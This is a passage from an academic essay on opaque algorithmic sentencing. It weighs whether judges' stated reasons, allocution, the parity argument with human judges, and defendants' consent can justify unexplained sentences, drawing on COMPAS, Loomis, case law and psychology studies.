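| Duff | What was wrong with this offence and why it deserves this much censure | Mainly the offender |
| Isaac Taylor | Little in words, but people must be able to see what the sentence condemns and that somebody with standing decided it | The community, including victims |
| Lazar | The rules and evidence, whether like cases get like treatment, how easily the result could have been different, and who is responsible | Any reasonably competent citizen, sometimes through representatives |
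| Maclure | How the decision came about and what justifies it, in terms that people of different outlooks could accept | The people it affects |
| Pamuk | The moral and political choices behind the system, and who gains and loses from it | The public |

A state could meet one of these demands and ignore another. Having a committee of legislators examine a sentencing program in private might satisfy Lazar, who allows representatives to receive explanations on the public's behalf when there is good reason for secrecy, but the prisoner would learn nothing about her own sentence. A careful letter to each prisoner would largely meet Duff's demand, but the public would still be unable to judge the program as a whole.

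### The right to speak before sentence

Before sentencing, a federal judge in the United States must also address the defendant personally and let him say what he wants in mitigation. This right, known as allocution, descends from the old English practice of asking convicted felons whether they knew any reason why the court should not pass judgment. In *Green v. United States* (1961), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that even the most persuasive lawyer may not be able to speak for a defendant as he might, "with halting eloquence, speak for himself".

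One purpose of letting a defendant speak at sentencing is to give the judge information, and a computer could use that information too. Loomis's COMPAS scores came with the presentence report, so nothing he said at the sentencing hearing could have changed them, though it could have changed Judge Horne's mind. A language model that read a transcript of the hearing could use the defendant's words, perhaps more consistently than a tired judge would. But the defendant wouldn't know how his words had affected the result. He might describe his terrible childhood to explain his anger, and the model might treat it as a sign that he will reoffend. A judge who was leaning that way could tell him so and let him respond.

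Informing the court can't be the federal rule's only purpose, because the rule makes no exception for defendants whose sentence the law has already fixed. Duff thinks a court should hear from the offender when it decides her sentence, even though it has the final word. In an interview with The Art of Crime (2025), Duff and the philosopher Sandra Marshall describe the trial as calling a citizen to answer for what she has done, which treats her as a responsible member of the community.

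An infallible system would not need to hear the robber speak to reach the just sentence. If she should still be able to speak, it is because answering for a wrong requires people to answer to. A language model could ask her questions and write a moving response to her apology. But she wronged the shopkeeper and the public, and a program can't accept an apology on their behalf unless they have somehow authorised it to, which seems a strange thing to authorise. Pamuk makes the more practical point that automation removes the personal contact in which people can argue their own case to an official.

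A hearing needs more than a judge's presence. If Joe lets the robber speak for ten minutes and then reads out a number that ProTRACTOR printed that morning, the hearing is only for show. For her words to count, he would have to be willing to change the number because of them, and he never is. He should also tell her how he understood what she said, so that she knows he listened.

### Whether the judge's reasons are enough

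Ryberg, in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022), argues that someone can value judges' reasons without being committed to any view about whether algorithms should be transparent. He thinks there are strong reasons for transparency, but that people who call for it seldom say exactly what is wrong with opacity.

A judge could, for instance, give an opaque risk score a little weight and then explain that she chose four years because the robber planned the crime and threatened a frail man. Someone who speaks for the community has then given the robber a full account of the wrong. Publishing the score's formula would add nothing to that account.

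Ryberg's point is convincing when a judge treats the system's output as advice, but much weaker when she defers to it. If ProTRACTOR chose four years and Joe then wrote an opinion about planning and a frail victim, he would be guessing at the reasons for the program's answer. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that post-hoc explanations are presented as the reasons behind a decision but are, at most, reasons that could justify it. Joe's opinion would have the same defect. Even if the program were infallible, so that some good justification must exist, he might pick the wrong one and condemn the robber for planning a crime that she committed on impulse. The next section discusses the separate problem of whether human judges' stated reasons are the ones that moved them.

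#### Reasons from the legislature

Perhaps someone other than the judge could give the reasons. A legislature could debate a sentencing system, adopt it openly and explain why. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which is about medicine, argues that if people can find the reason for a decision by looking at the institutions around it, anyone who insists on hearing it from the decision-maker needs a further argument.

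An arrangement like this would partly satisfy Lazar, who accepts explanations of whole systems as well as of single decisions. It also resembles the English life sentence for murder, where the condemnation comes from Parliament. But Parliament decided that murder deserves life, whereas a legislature that adopts a neural network decides only that robbers should get whatever sentence the network produces. The legislature can explain why it chose the network, perhaps because the network is more consistent than judges, but not what made a particular robbery bad enough to deserve 26 months.

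This reply works better the more of the rules legislators have read and approved, so it is strongest for transparent systems, where it is least needed. If legislators had voted for a rule that added eight months for attacks on frail victims, for example, they could reasonably claim to have condemned those attacks.

#### A just sentence without a reason

One objection is that an unexplained sentence does lose something, but too little to matter. Suppose a robber deserves three years in prison. A judge gives her five and thoughtfully explains what she did wrong, while an opaque system gives her three without explanation. Nearly any prisoner would choose the three years, and it is hard to tell her that she should serve two undeserved years to get an explanation.

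Because ProTRACTOR is only as good as Judy, the example of Judy and Joe shows at most that courts should prefer Judy when the sentences are equally good. It doesn't show how much worse her sentences would have to be before Joe became the better choice. Condemnation also depends on accuracy. If a longer sentence condemns a more serious wrong, then the judge who gives five years has condemned the robber for something worse than the robber did, and explaining the sentence doesn't correct that.

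A state's condemnation may also be worth less than Isaac Taylor's argument assumes. He discusses Tommie Shelby's view that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn the people who commit them. If so, losing the condemnation would matter little. Taylor replies that the hypocrisy is at least easier to see when public officials remain in charge of sentences.

Lazar thinks that if good outcomes were enough to justify a system, they would also justify a wise and kind dictator, whom people have reason to overthrow simply because he is a dictator. But a sentencing system that an elected legislature adopts, and can switch off next year, is very different from a dictator. The comparison works better against a system that officials can't remove, or one that a legislature keeps renewing because nobody knows enough about it to object.

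Courts may be able to provide both the explanation and the shorter sentence. A judge could hear the robber's case, decide on five years and write down her reasons before seeing the system's answer. If the system had proved more reliable than judges, the law could treat its three-year sentence as a maximum. The robber would serve the shorter term and would still have heard, from someone who speaks for the community, what she did wrong. The public would still not know why the system chose three years, so this arrangement would come closer to meeting Duff's demand than Lazar's.

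## Whether human judges can be inspected any better

When Judge Joe follows a program and then writes an opinion, he is guessing at the program's reasons. But a judge who decides a case herself may also be guessing when she explains why she chose a four-year sentence, and nobody can check. Some defenders of opaque systems therefore argue that criminal courts already depend on reasoning that nobody can inspect.

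### The parity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suggest that critics judge programs too strictly because of an "unrealistically high estimate of the degree of transparency attainable from human decision-makers". Vincent Chiao, who wants critics to compare computers with the courts we have, wrote in the same year that worries about transparency apply even more urgently to the ways courts already decide criminal cases. He returned to the question in a chapter of *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, which Ryberg and Roberts edited in 2022. Put as premises, the argument is:

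1. Nobody can inspect a human judge's reasoning any better than an opaque system's.
2. People accept judges' sentences all the same.
3. Decisions with equal stakes should meet the same standard of transparency, whoever or whatever makes them.
4. So a system's opacity is not enough by itself to rule it out.

Zerilli and colleagues were responding to proposals like one made in 2018 by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee called for keeping AI systems out of decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the systems could fully explain those decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Nobody demands as much of a judge, who explains a decision by saying what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, as people do in ordinary life. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that is a satisfactory explanation, even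 though it leaves out everything that happened in her brain.

Zerilli and colleagues think programs should offer the same kind of explanation that human judges give, such as which factors counted, how heavily, and what would have changed the result. They support a right to explanation and object only to the idea that a good explanation has to expose a system's inner workings.

Other writers on sentencing share at least the first premise. Virginia Law Weekly's *AI and Algorithms in Criminal Sentencing* reports that the law professor Deborah Hellman called judicial decision-making a "black box" because it is hard or impossible to know how much weight a judge gives each factor. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) goes further and suggests that computerised sentencing may be more transparent than judges. That is plausible for a program that applies published rules, but not for a large neural network.

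### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collected much of the evidence for the first premise. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

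In another of their experiments, which is closer to a courtroom, students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. Some saw him behave warmly and others coldly. His coldness made the second group find his accent more irritating, but many of them thought the accent had made them like him less. A judge who dislikes a surly defendant could similarly find his apology unconvincing and sincerely believe that she gave him a longer sentence because of it.

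Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they offer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt that the stocking experiment shows this. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and preferred the last one as long as it seemed no worse. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, and "this one feels nicest" would have been an honest report of what moved them. The shoppers also had no real difference to report, whereas a judge can cite the gravity of the crime and a criminal record, which clearly do affect sentences. She may miss a smaller influence and still be right about the main ones.

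The best-known evidence about judges comes from a study of Israeli parole decisions by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), which recorded when judges made each decision and when they stopped to eat. The judges granted most requests at the start of a session, hardly any at the end, and most again after a meal. Judges would not give hunger or tiredness as a reason for refusing parole, so if either caused the pattern, their stated reasons left out a major cause of their decisions.

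Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then used simulations to show that sensible planning could produce part of it. Refusals take less time than grants, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end her session with refusals. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* still lists hunger among the things that make judges inconsistent, but the Danziger study is poor evidence of how much it matters. Different judges give very different sentences for the same file, which is firmer evidence that something besides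 the file affects sentences.

People also overestimate how well they understand judges. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Online participants read about a person or an algorithm that had to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease on an MRI scan or pick someone to hire. They rated how well they understood how the person or algorithm would decide, and gave the person higher ratings in all three cases.

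A different group first had to explain how the person or the algorithm would do the task. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know, and these participants rated their understanding of both lower. The ratings for the person fell further, in some cases enough to eliminate the gap between the two. Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume an expert reasons as they would. In support of this, participants who first thought about how they differed from a radiologist lowered their ratings for the radiologist but not for an algorithm.

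These experiments measure how confident people feel, but overconfident people may still know something. People know a good deal about how other people think, so where the gap narrowed without vanishing, some of what remained may reflect that knowledge. The evidence supports a weaker first premise, that a judge can't fully report what caused her sentence and that no one, including her, should be confident that she has.

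### Reasons that a higher court can test

A judge's stated reasons can be useful even when they aren't the whole cause of her decision. In American federal courts, a statute requires the judge to state in open court why she is imposing the particular sentence. If she sentences within a guideline range that spans more than 24 months, she must say why she chose that point in the range. If she goes outside the range, she must give specific reasons in court and in writing. The Supreme Court held in *Rita v. United States* (2007) that she must say enough to show that she considered the arguments and had a reasoned basis for her decision. A few sentences may be enough when she stays within the guidelines.

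Alejandra Tapia benefited from judges' duty to state their reasons. A federal judge gave her 51 months, the top of her guideline range, and said she should be in prison long enough to complete a drug treatment programme. In *Tapia v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law doesn't allow judges to lengthen a prison term for the sake of rehabilitation, and it sent her case back. The justices could rule without knowing what had really moved the judge, because the judge had openly relied on a reason the law forbids.

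If the judge had not mentioned the programme and had cited Tapia's record instead, the same sentence would probably have stood. An appeal can correct a bad reason that the judge admits to, but not one that she conceals or doesn't know about. Zerilli and colleagues add that appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's use of discretion or her view of a witness's honesty. Many federal defendants also give up most of their rights of appeal when they plead guilty.

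Still, a bare score gives an appeal court even less to review, which counts in favour of judges. This advantage is smaller when a judge uses a score and then writes her own reasons. Deeks (2019) argues in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI* that sentencing judges have a motive to demand explanations of the tools they use, because they must give reasons and worry that a higher court will reverse them.

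An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that officials who use AI should be held to the existing standard for human decisions. The agency would explain its decision in ordinary language and stay responsible for it, but nobody would have to publish the mathematics. This works well for a decision about welfare benefits, where an official can check the applicant's income against the legal limit and vouch for the result herself. A judge can't vouch for a 26-month sentence in that way if a program chose the number.

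Giving a reason can also change how a person decides later. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and explained why they had preferred it. This seems to support the first premise too, but in later experiments, people who chose between the same two faces again tended to pick the one they had defended.

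Giving a reason can change how a person decides later, an effect some philosophers call "mindshaping". A person who gives a reason commits herself to acting on it, and other people criticise her if she doesn't. A judge who says she showed mercy because of a burglar's age may be wrong about that, but saying it makes her more likely to take age into account next time. An explanation produced by a method like LIME has no such effect on the network it describes. However, the evidence for mindshaping comes mostly from studies using faces and opinion surveys, and the effect can be harmful. A judge who wrongly attributes a harsh sentence to a lack of remorse may start to see a lack of remorse in other defendants too.

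### What people can find out by asking or looking

A defence lawyer can ask a judge at the hearing whether she has taken his client's sobriety into account, and she can answer and even change her mind. Once she has ruled, American law largely protects her from such questions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he reached a decision. The Supreme Court disapproved and compared him to a judge, whose mental processes nobody may examine in this way.

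Judges are therefore opaque partly by legal choice. The reasons include judicial independence and the privacy of a person's thoughts, but a program has no privacy to protect. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh mention this difference in a 2022 paper that defends a stricter standard for machines, although they base their case on two other arguments.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's main example for the first argument is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. One could explain the crash in the terms people use for one another: the control system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That leaves out what engineers needed to know, that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, which was faulty. People design programs and can change the design, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we should by default make programs as transparent as feasible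 at a reasonable cost. We can't do the same for a brain, because nobody understands its design well enough or can easily rewire it.

Northpointe could have published the weights in COMPAS, which no one could have done for the weight Judge Horne gave to each factor. This difference is a strong argument against secrecy, because a company can hardly excuse withholding a formula on the grounds that judges are unable to disclose theirs. The argument is weaker against a neural network, because engineers who open one will find millions of weights rather than a single fault such as an overworked sensor. It also supports access for engineers and auditors more clearly than it supports an explanation for each defendant.

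Their second argument concerns neural networks. They imagine one that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, each recording the colour of a pixel. It might rely heavily on a combination such as the seventh power of one number divided by the cube of another, which nobody can translate into a reason. Zerilli and colleagues want programs to explain themselves as people do, but there may be no true explanation of that kind for this network.

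A judge shares the offender's concepts, and even the influences she hides usually have names, such as fear, dislike or tiredness. A lawyer who tells his client to wear a suit to court is guessing at a hidden influence, probably correctly. He could not give similar advice about the pixels. A rough idea of what might sway a judge is better than none, although Bonezzi's experiments give reason not to trust such guesses too far.

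This difference supports a stricter standard for large neural networks but hardly matters for a points-based scorecard. A language model is harder to classify because it gives reasons in ordinary words, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

### One repeated error or many different ones

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that programs are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them transparent enough. He thinks the hidden processes of human minds are stable and much the same from one person to the next, because those minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings. Opaque programs change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas a program may develop new ways of being racist and new ways to hide it.

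Hill overstates how uniform people are, at least among judges, whose sentences for the same case can differ by years. But he is right that courts have long experience of how judges go wrong. He also concedes that the difference might disappear if people had long observed one kind of opaque AI that developed slowly. His argument therefore supports testing programs thoroughly and changing them rarely, but not necessarily insisting on seeing how they work.

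A program's mistakes are also distributed differently from those of judges. Suppose a state sentences 10,000 people a year, and a quarter of them have a juvenile record that the law tells courts to ignore. The state could divide the cases equally among 50 judges, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being someone who wrongly adds a year for a juvenile record, or it could use one system with the same chance of having that fault.

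| | 50 judges | One system |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrongly get an extra year, on average | 250 | 250 |
| Chance that nobody does | about 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance that all 2,500 do | practically zero | 10% |

The average harm is identical, but the system could cause a disaster that the judges would almost certainly avoid. A fault in the system is also harder to notice. A judge who adds a year stands out because most of her colleagues don't, but if one system decides every case, the extra year looks like the normal sentence for someone with a juvenile record. Once somebody finds the fault, however, the state can correct it everywhere at once and work out which prisoners it affected. Correcting the judges would require finding about five of them separately.

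The example favors judges by assuming that they make mistakes independently. Judges in one state often share a legal education, a professional culture and some prejudices. If all 50 share a bias, dividing the cases among them does not protect defendants from it.

Zerilli and colleagues answer the objection that one program can affect millions of people by pointing out that a national supreme court does too. They think wide reach raises the stakes and so calls for more transparency from both people and programs. Their reply is fair, but supreme courts usually publish long opinions, and in many countries dissenting judges publish theirs as well. A national sentencing program would have to meet a demanding standard if people treated it like a supreme court.

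### Deciding the same case twice

In one respect, an opaque system is easier to inspect than a judge, because someone with access can rerun it with one fact changed. A judge who decided the same case twice would remember her first answer and probably guess what was being tested. Researchers can give different versions of a file to different judges, as in the appeal experiment with 31 federal judges, but the results only describe judges as a group. A particular defendant can't learn from them whether his own judge would have given a woman a lighter sentence.

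If a program had made the Israeli parole boards' decisions, researchers might have settled the argument over them quickly by submitting the same prisoner's file at nine in the morning and again just before lunch. Because judges made the decisions, researchers had to infer the effect of a meal from cases that differed in many other ways, and they still disagreed about it years later.

This counts against the first premise but helps the defenders of opaque systems, since a program nobody can follow may still be easier to check for bias than a judge. A defendant gains little from this, though, if the program's owner won't let the defense lawyer run it. Rerunning COMPAS once with Loomis's sex changed could have shown him whether being male made any difference to his scores.

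### What parity would prove

Even if judges and programs were equally hard to inspect, that wouldn't show that opaque programs are acceptable. Someone who believes that hidden reasoning makes a sentence unacceptable could equally conclude that present sentencing is unacceptable too. To choose between these conclusions, we have to ask why people accept judges' sentences.

People may accept judges whose reasoning they can't inspect because somebody has to pass sentence and until recently only people could. That doesn't commit them to accepting the same opacity in machines. If they accept judges because of public hearings, stated reasons and appeals, a program would need safeguards that serve the same purpose. And if they accept judges because they think they understand how judges decide, Bonezzi's experiments suggest that they are partly mistaken. This is a problem for the parity argument,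 because the evidence for its first premise weakens its second. The more people have overestimated their understanding of judges, the less their acceptance shows about what is acceptable.

The parity argument defeats one common objection, that a sentence is illegitimate whenever nobody can trace everything that caused it, because no court has ever met that standard. It doesn't defeat the objection that a prison sentence needs reasons that someone will stand by and a higher court can test. Judges can give such reasons, though they often do so badly, and an opaque score on its own can't. The argument also doesn't refute the claim that someone who speaks for the community should condemn the offence.

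Chiao would say that the useful question is which method does better. He cites a study of bail in New York City between 2008 and 2013, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm predicted crime more accurately than judges did, even when the researchers required the racial make-up of those detained to match that of those arrested. But in Dane County, the judge did better than the formula's recommendations. Both results concern pretrial decisions, not sentences, and they show that which method does better depends on the tool and the court.

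If the comparison shows that present sentencing falls short, courts could respond without buying a program by publishing each judge's sentences in comparable cases. A defendant could then see whether his judge was unusually harsh to people like him. France, by contrast, made it a crime in 2019 to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyse, compare or predict how they decide.

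## Whether consent makes an unexplained sentence acceptable

A defendant who learned how much judges' sentences vary might prefer to be sentenced by an opaque system. If she agreed to it, perhaps she could no longer complain that nobody had explained her sentence. Consent can make this sort of difference, as it does in surgery, which would be an assault if the surgeon operated against the patient's will.

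### What counts as consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe consent as having four parts: the person who consents, the person she permits to act, what that person may do to her, and the explanation under which she permits it. On the traditional account, her consent is valid if she has reasonable information about what will happen, is competent to decide, and chooses voluntarily. She must also have the power to give the permission; for example, nobody can make slavery acceptable by agreeing to become a slave.

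People use the word "consent" for several different things:

- Actual consent: she says yes beforehand.
- Hypothetical consent: she would have said yes if someone had asked her under fair conditions.
- Collective consent: a body that represents her, such as a legislature, says yes for everybody.
- Acceptance after the fact: she goes along with the decision once she knows what it is.

Acceptance after the fact is weak evidence that a method was fair. A prisoner may accept her sentence because it turned out to be short, or she may say she accepts it because she hopes that saying so will please a parole board. In either case, she hasn't agreed to the risk of a long sentence.

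### Choosing between a judge and a system

States punish offenders without asking for their consent. But in 1983 the philosopher Carlos Nino argued that someone who knowingly commits a crime thereby consents to becoming liable to its legal punishment. Even if he was right, a robber who knew the maximum sentence didn't agree to any particular way of choosing a sentence below it.

Suppose a woman has pleaded guilty to robbery, and the court lets her choose how she is sentenced. Either a judge will hear her, sentence her and explain the sentence, or an opaque system will sentence her without explanation. She has a lawyer, and she must choose before she sees the system's sentence.

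American law already allows some similar choices. A defendant can choose to have a judge, rather than a jury, decide whether she is guilty. In federal courts she can then ask the judge to state his findings of fact, so she gets more explanation than a jury would have given her. Texas offers a closer precedent, because a defendant there can choose to have her sentence set by a jury, which gives no reasons. But jurors can speak for the community, so this option suggests only that a defendant can give up her own claim to reasons, not that she can authorise anyone or anything to sentence her.

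#### What the court would have to tell her

Nobody can tell the defendant how the system will reason about her case, but the court could tell her who built it, what information it uses, what sentences it has given to people with similar crimes and records, and how those compare with judges' sentences. The court should also tell her whether she could appeal and whether anyone would use the system's output again.

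Courts accept plea bargains from defendants who have even less information than this. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors need not disclose evidence that could discredit their witnesses. A defendant can validly give up a right if she understands what the right is and roughly how it would apply to her, even if she doesn't know how much it would have helped. By that standard, the robber could consent to a system nobody can explain. That standard may be too low, since a defendant in Ruiz's position may plead guilty because she wrongly thinks the evidence against her is strong.

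#### Whether she could refuse

The robber's choice is free only if she has a decent alternative. If she would have to wait nine months in jail for a judge, but the system could sentence her tomorrow, she might agree to use the system just to get out sooner.

Courts tolerate heavy pressure on defendants in plea bargaining. Paul Hayes faced a charge in Kentucky of passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty, and threatened otherwise to charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, a jury convicted him, and he got life. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Ten years earlier, in *United States v. Jackson*, it had struck down part of a kidnapping law under which only defendants who insisted on a jury could receive the death penalty,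 because this needlessly discouraged them from using their right to a jury trial. The robber would need protection like that in *Jackson*, because her agreement would mean very little if people got longer sentences for choosing the judge.

Refusing to be sentenced by an opaque system could count against a defendant even if no official meant to punish refusal. Defendants with little to hide may accept the offer because they expect the system to treat them well. Judges might then suspect that anyone who refuses is hiding something, and sentence them more harshly. This would push more people to accept, until hardly anyone dared to refuse. To prevent this, a court could make the offer to randomly chosen defendants and not tell the judge who had received it.

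#### Whether anyone else has a say

The robber can waive only her own claim to an explanation. If the court also owes reasons to the public, as Lazar's account of legitimate authority implies, she can't release it from that duty. The shopkeeper she threatened may also want to hear a judge say what she did to him. American law already gives others a say in who tries a case. A federal defendant can give up a jury only if the prosecutor and the judge agree, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in *Singer v. United States* (1965).

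Giving the shopkeeper a veto would go too far, because he could use it to get her a harsher sentencer. But he and other citizens have a good claim to influence whether courts make such offers at all.

### Consent to opaque medical tools

Patients can consent to treatment that depends on an opaque program. Suppose a program classifies a lump on a woman's scan as probably cancerous, but her doctor can't explain how it reached that result. He can still tell her how often the program is right about patients like her, what an operation would involve and what will probably happen if she waits. She can ask for a biopsy, see another doctor or refuse the operation.

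The patient doesn't need to know the program's reasoning because she has other ways to protect herself. A convicted robber lacks most of them. Once the system sets her sentence at six years, she can't withdraw or ask another court to start again, except through an appeal for which she has few grounds. For her consent to protect her as well as the patient's does, the court would have to give her something to replace the freedom to leave.

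Kim and Routledge think a later explanation can partly do this. They write about businesses that make decisions with machine learning, such as lenders and social networks. Their argument, in slightly different words, is:

1. Nobody can fully explain beforehand how such a system will use a person's data or what it will conclude.
2. Her consent is therefore incomplete unless the company gives her good reason to trust it with what neither of them can foresee.
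3. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps to give her that reason in a way nothing else does.
4. So people who consent to such decisions have a right to an explanation afterwards.

Kim and Routledge divide this right in two. The first part is a right to a remedial explanation, for people whom the system has harmed or wronged. Jamie Hansson and her husband both applied for Apple's credit card in 2019, and his limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that without a real explanation, someone like her can't tell who should put things right or how, and that a genuine apology has to include an explanation.

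An updating explanation is for everyone whose data the company uses, harmed or not, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it. The comparison is with a patient who lets a surgeon remove tissue, and who should be able to refuse if the hospital later wants to use it for research. A sentencing system might raise the same problem if a parole board wanted to reuse its assessment of the robber years later, because she agreed to let the system sentence her but not to let it advise on her release.

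The third premise is the weakest, because a company could also show that it deserves trust by paying for independent tests or letting an outside panel overturn its decisions. Kim and Routledge say at one point that readiness to explain is a fitting sign of accountability but "perhaps not exhaustive". If other assurances work just as well, the right to an explanation doesn't follow.

Their argument is also hard to apply to courts. They say that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. A state doesn't need an offender's consent to sentence her, so their argument doesn't help Loomis, who was never asked to consent. It does apply to the robber, because the court asked for her agreement. But if the system is a large neural network, nobody can give her the specific explanation the court would owe her. If Kim and Routledge are right, the court therefore can't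 get her full consent to such a system.

### What a cautious person would choose

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the robber actually agrees, as long as a sensible person in her position would. Suppose a court assigns her one of five judges at random, who would give her 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 years for her crime. An opaque system would give her 3.5, 4 or 4.5 years, each equally likely.

| | Random judge | Opaque system |
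|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest sentence | 7 years | 4.5 years |
| Chance of less than 3.5 years | 60% | 0% |
| Reasons | Yes | No |

Someone who cares only about the average would choose the judge, because she gets the reasons for nothing. A cautious person worries more about the seven years. Suppose that the hardship of a sentence grows with the square of its length, so that seven years is about three times as bad as four. The average hardship is then

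judge: (2² + 3² + 3² + 5² + 7²) / 5 = 19.2

system: (3.5² + 4² + 4.5²) / 3 ≈ 16.2

Taking the square roots of these figures, the judge is as bad for the cautious person as a fixed sentence of about 4.38 years, and the system is as bad as one of about 4.02 years. She should choose the system unless she would accept more than about four extra months in prison to hear the judge's reasons.

Not everyone is this cautious. A mother who would lose her children if she served more than three years should choose the judge, who gives her a 60 per cent chance of keeping them. Reasons can also lead to shorter sentences. If an appeal court read the harshest judge's reasons and cut his seven years to five, the judges' average would fall to 3.6 years, and even the cautious person would do better with a judge.

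#### Who could reasonably object

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Applying this test means comparing the objections that different people could make, rather than asking what one chooser would prefer.

A man who gets seven years from the harshest judge can object that the system would have given him at most four and a half. A woman who gets four and a half years from the system can object that the most lenient judge would have given her two. Each is two and a half years worse off. If the crime deserves about four years, however, he serves three years he doesn't deserve, while she has mainly lost the chance of a shorter sentence than she deserves. She can still object that nobody explained her sentence, but it is hard to see how that could outweigh his three undeserved years.

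Her objection gets much stronger if a published guideline could have kept judges' sentences between 3.5 and 4.5 years, since judges give reasons. She could then reasonably reject the opaque system unless it did something valuable that the guideline couldn't.

#### Agreements nobody made

In 1973 Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A buyer can't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday by arguing that he would have agreed on Monday.

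Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but they can't assume agreement from a patient who is awake and says no. A defendant is awake and in the courtroom, so the court can ask her whether she consents.

A defender of the system can reply that the cautious person's choice was meant only to show that the system has some merit, not to bind anyone. That is fair, but the merit is then the narrower range of sentences, and anyone can weigh that against the loss of reasons without mentioning consent.

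### What a legislature can authorise

In a 1748 essay, David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Vredenburgh is concerned about institutions that people can't leave for the same reason. A vote in an elected legislature is better evidence of agreement than silence, but it is weakest as evidence that the people most affected by a sentencing law agree to it, since nearly every American state bars people in prison for felonies from voting.

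Few legislators could explain how a new drug works, but they can give an agency the power to test and approve drugs. Kim and Routledge think a right to explanation for a trusted third party, such as the government, could support people's consent to algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration's approval supports a patient's consent to a drug. This would work for a secret formula, which officials could read on everyone's behalf. But if nobody can explain the system, officials can only test its results, and they have no agreed measure of a just sentence to test them against.

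Legislators could still learn what they were voting for by running the system on several thousand past cases and comparing its sentences with the judges'. They could also set upper limits on its sentences and let its authority lapse after three years unless they renewed it. They would then have knowingly authorised a pattern of sentences, but not the considerations that produced it.

Those considerations include the choice between the aims of punishment. Tiarks (2021), in *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing*, points out that English law lists five purposes of sentencing without ranking them. In one case, a mentally ill man of previous good character had seriously injured someone with a hammer. The trial judge gave him a three-year community order with mental health treatment. The Court of Appeal thought he deserved retribution and replaced the order with five years in prison,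 although it knew that prison would increase his risk of suicide. A network that learned from such cases would apply a balance between treatment and retribution that no member of Parliament had voted for.

Parliament has already left this choice to judges without telling them how to make it. But the Court of Appeal said which purpose it was pursuing, so Parliament could read the judgment and change the law.

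### Experiments on public acceptance

Surveys might show more directly than legislative elections what people would accept. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 42 per cent of Americans found it acceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk of people up for parole, and 56 per cent did not. In *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, Simmons (2018) gave 600 people a story about a judge who used a predictive algorithm to help with a bail decision. He concluded that people are likely to accept such algorithms if the algorithms meet certain criteria.

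Such answers are hard to treat as the public's opinion of a sentencing method. Tiarks doubts that the public has a single view on punishment and cites research by Mike Hough and Julian Roberts, who found that people become less punitive when they learn more about a particular crime.

#### Judges, algorithms and mixtures of the two

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two large experiments on Americans. In the first, each person read one of three stories in which John Smith sought a refund for a camera, bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. The second experiment used only the bail story. People rated the fairness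 of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change in the story | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

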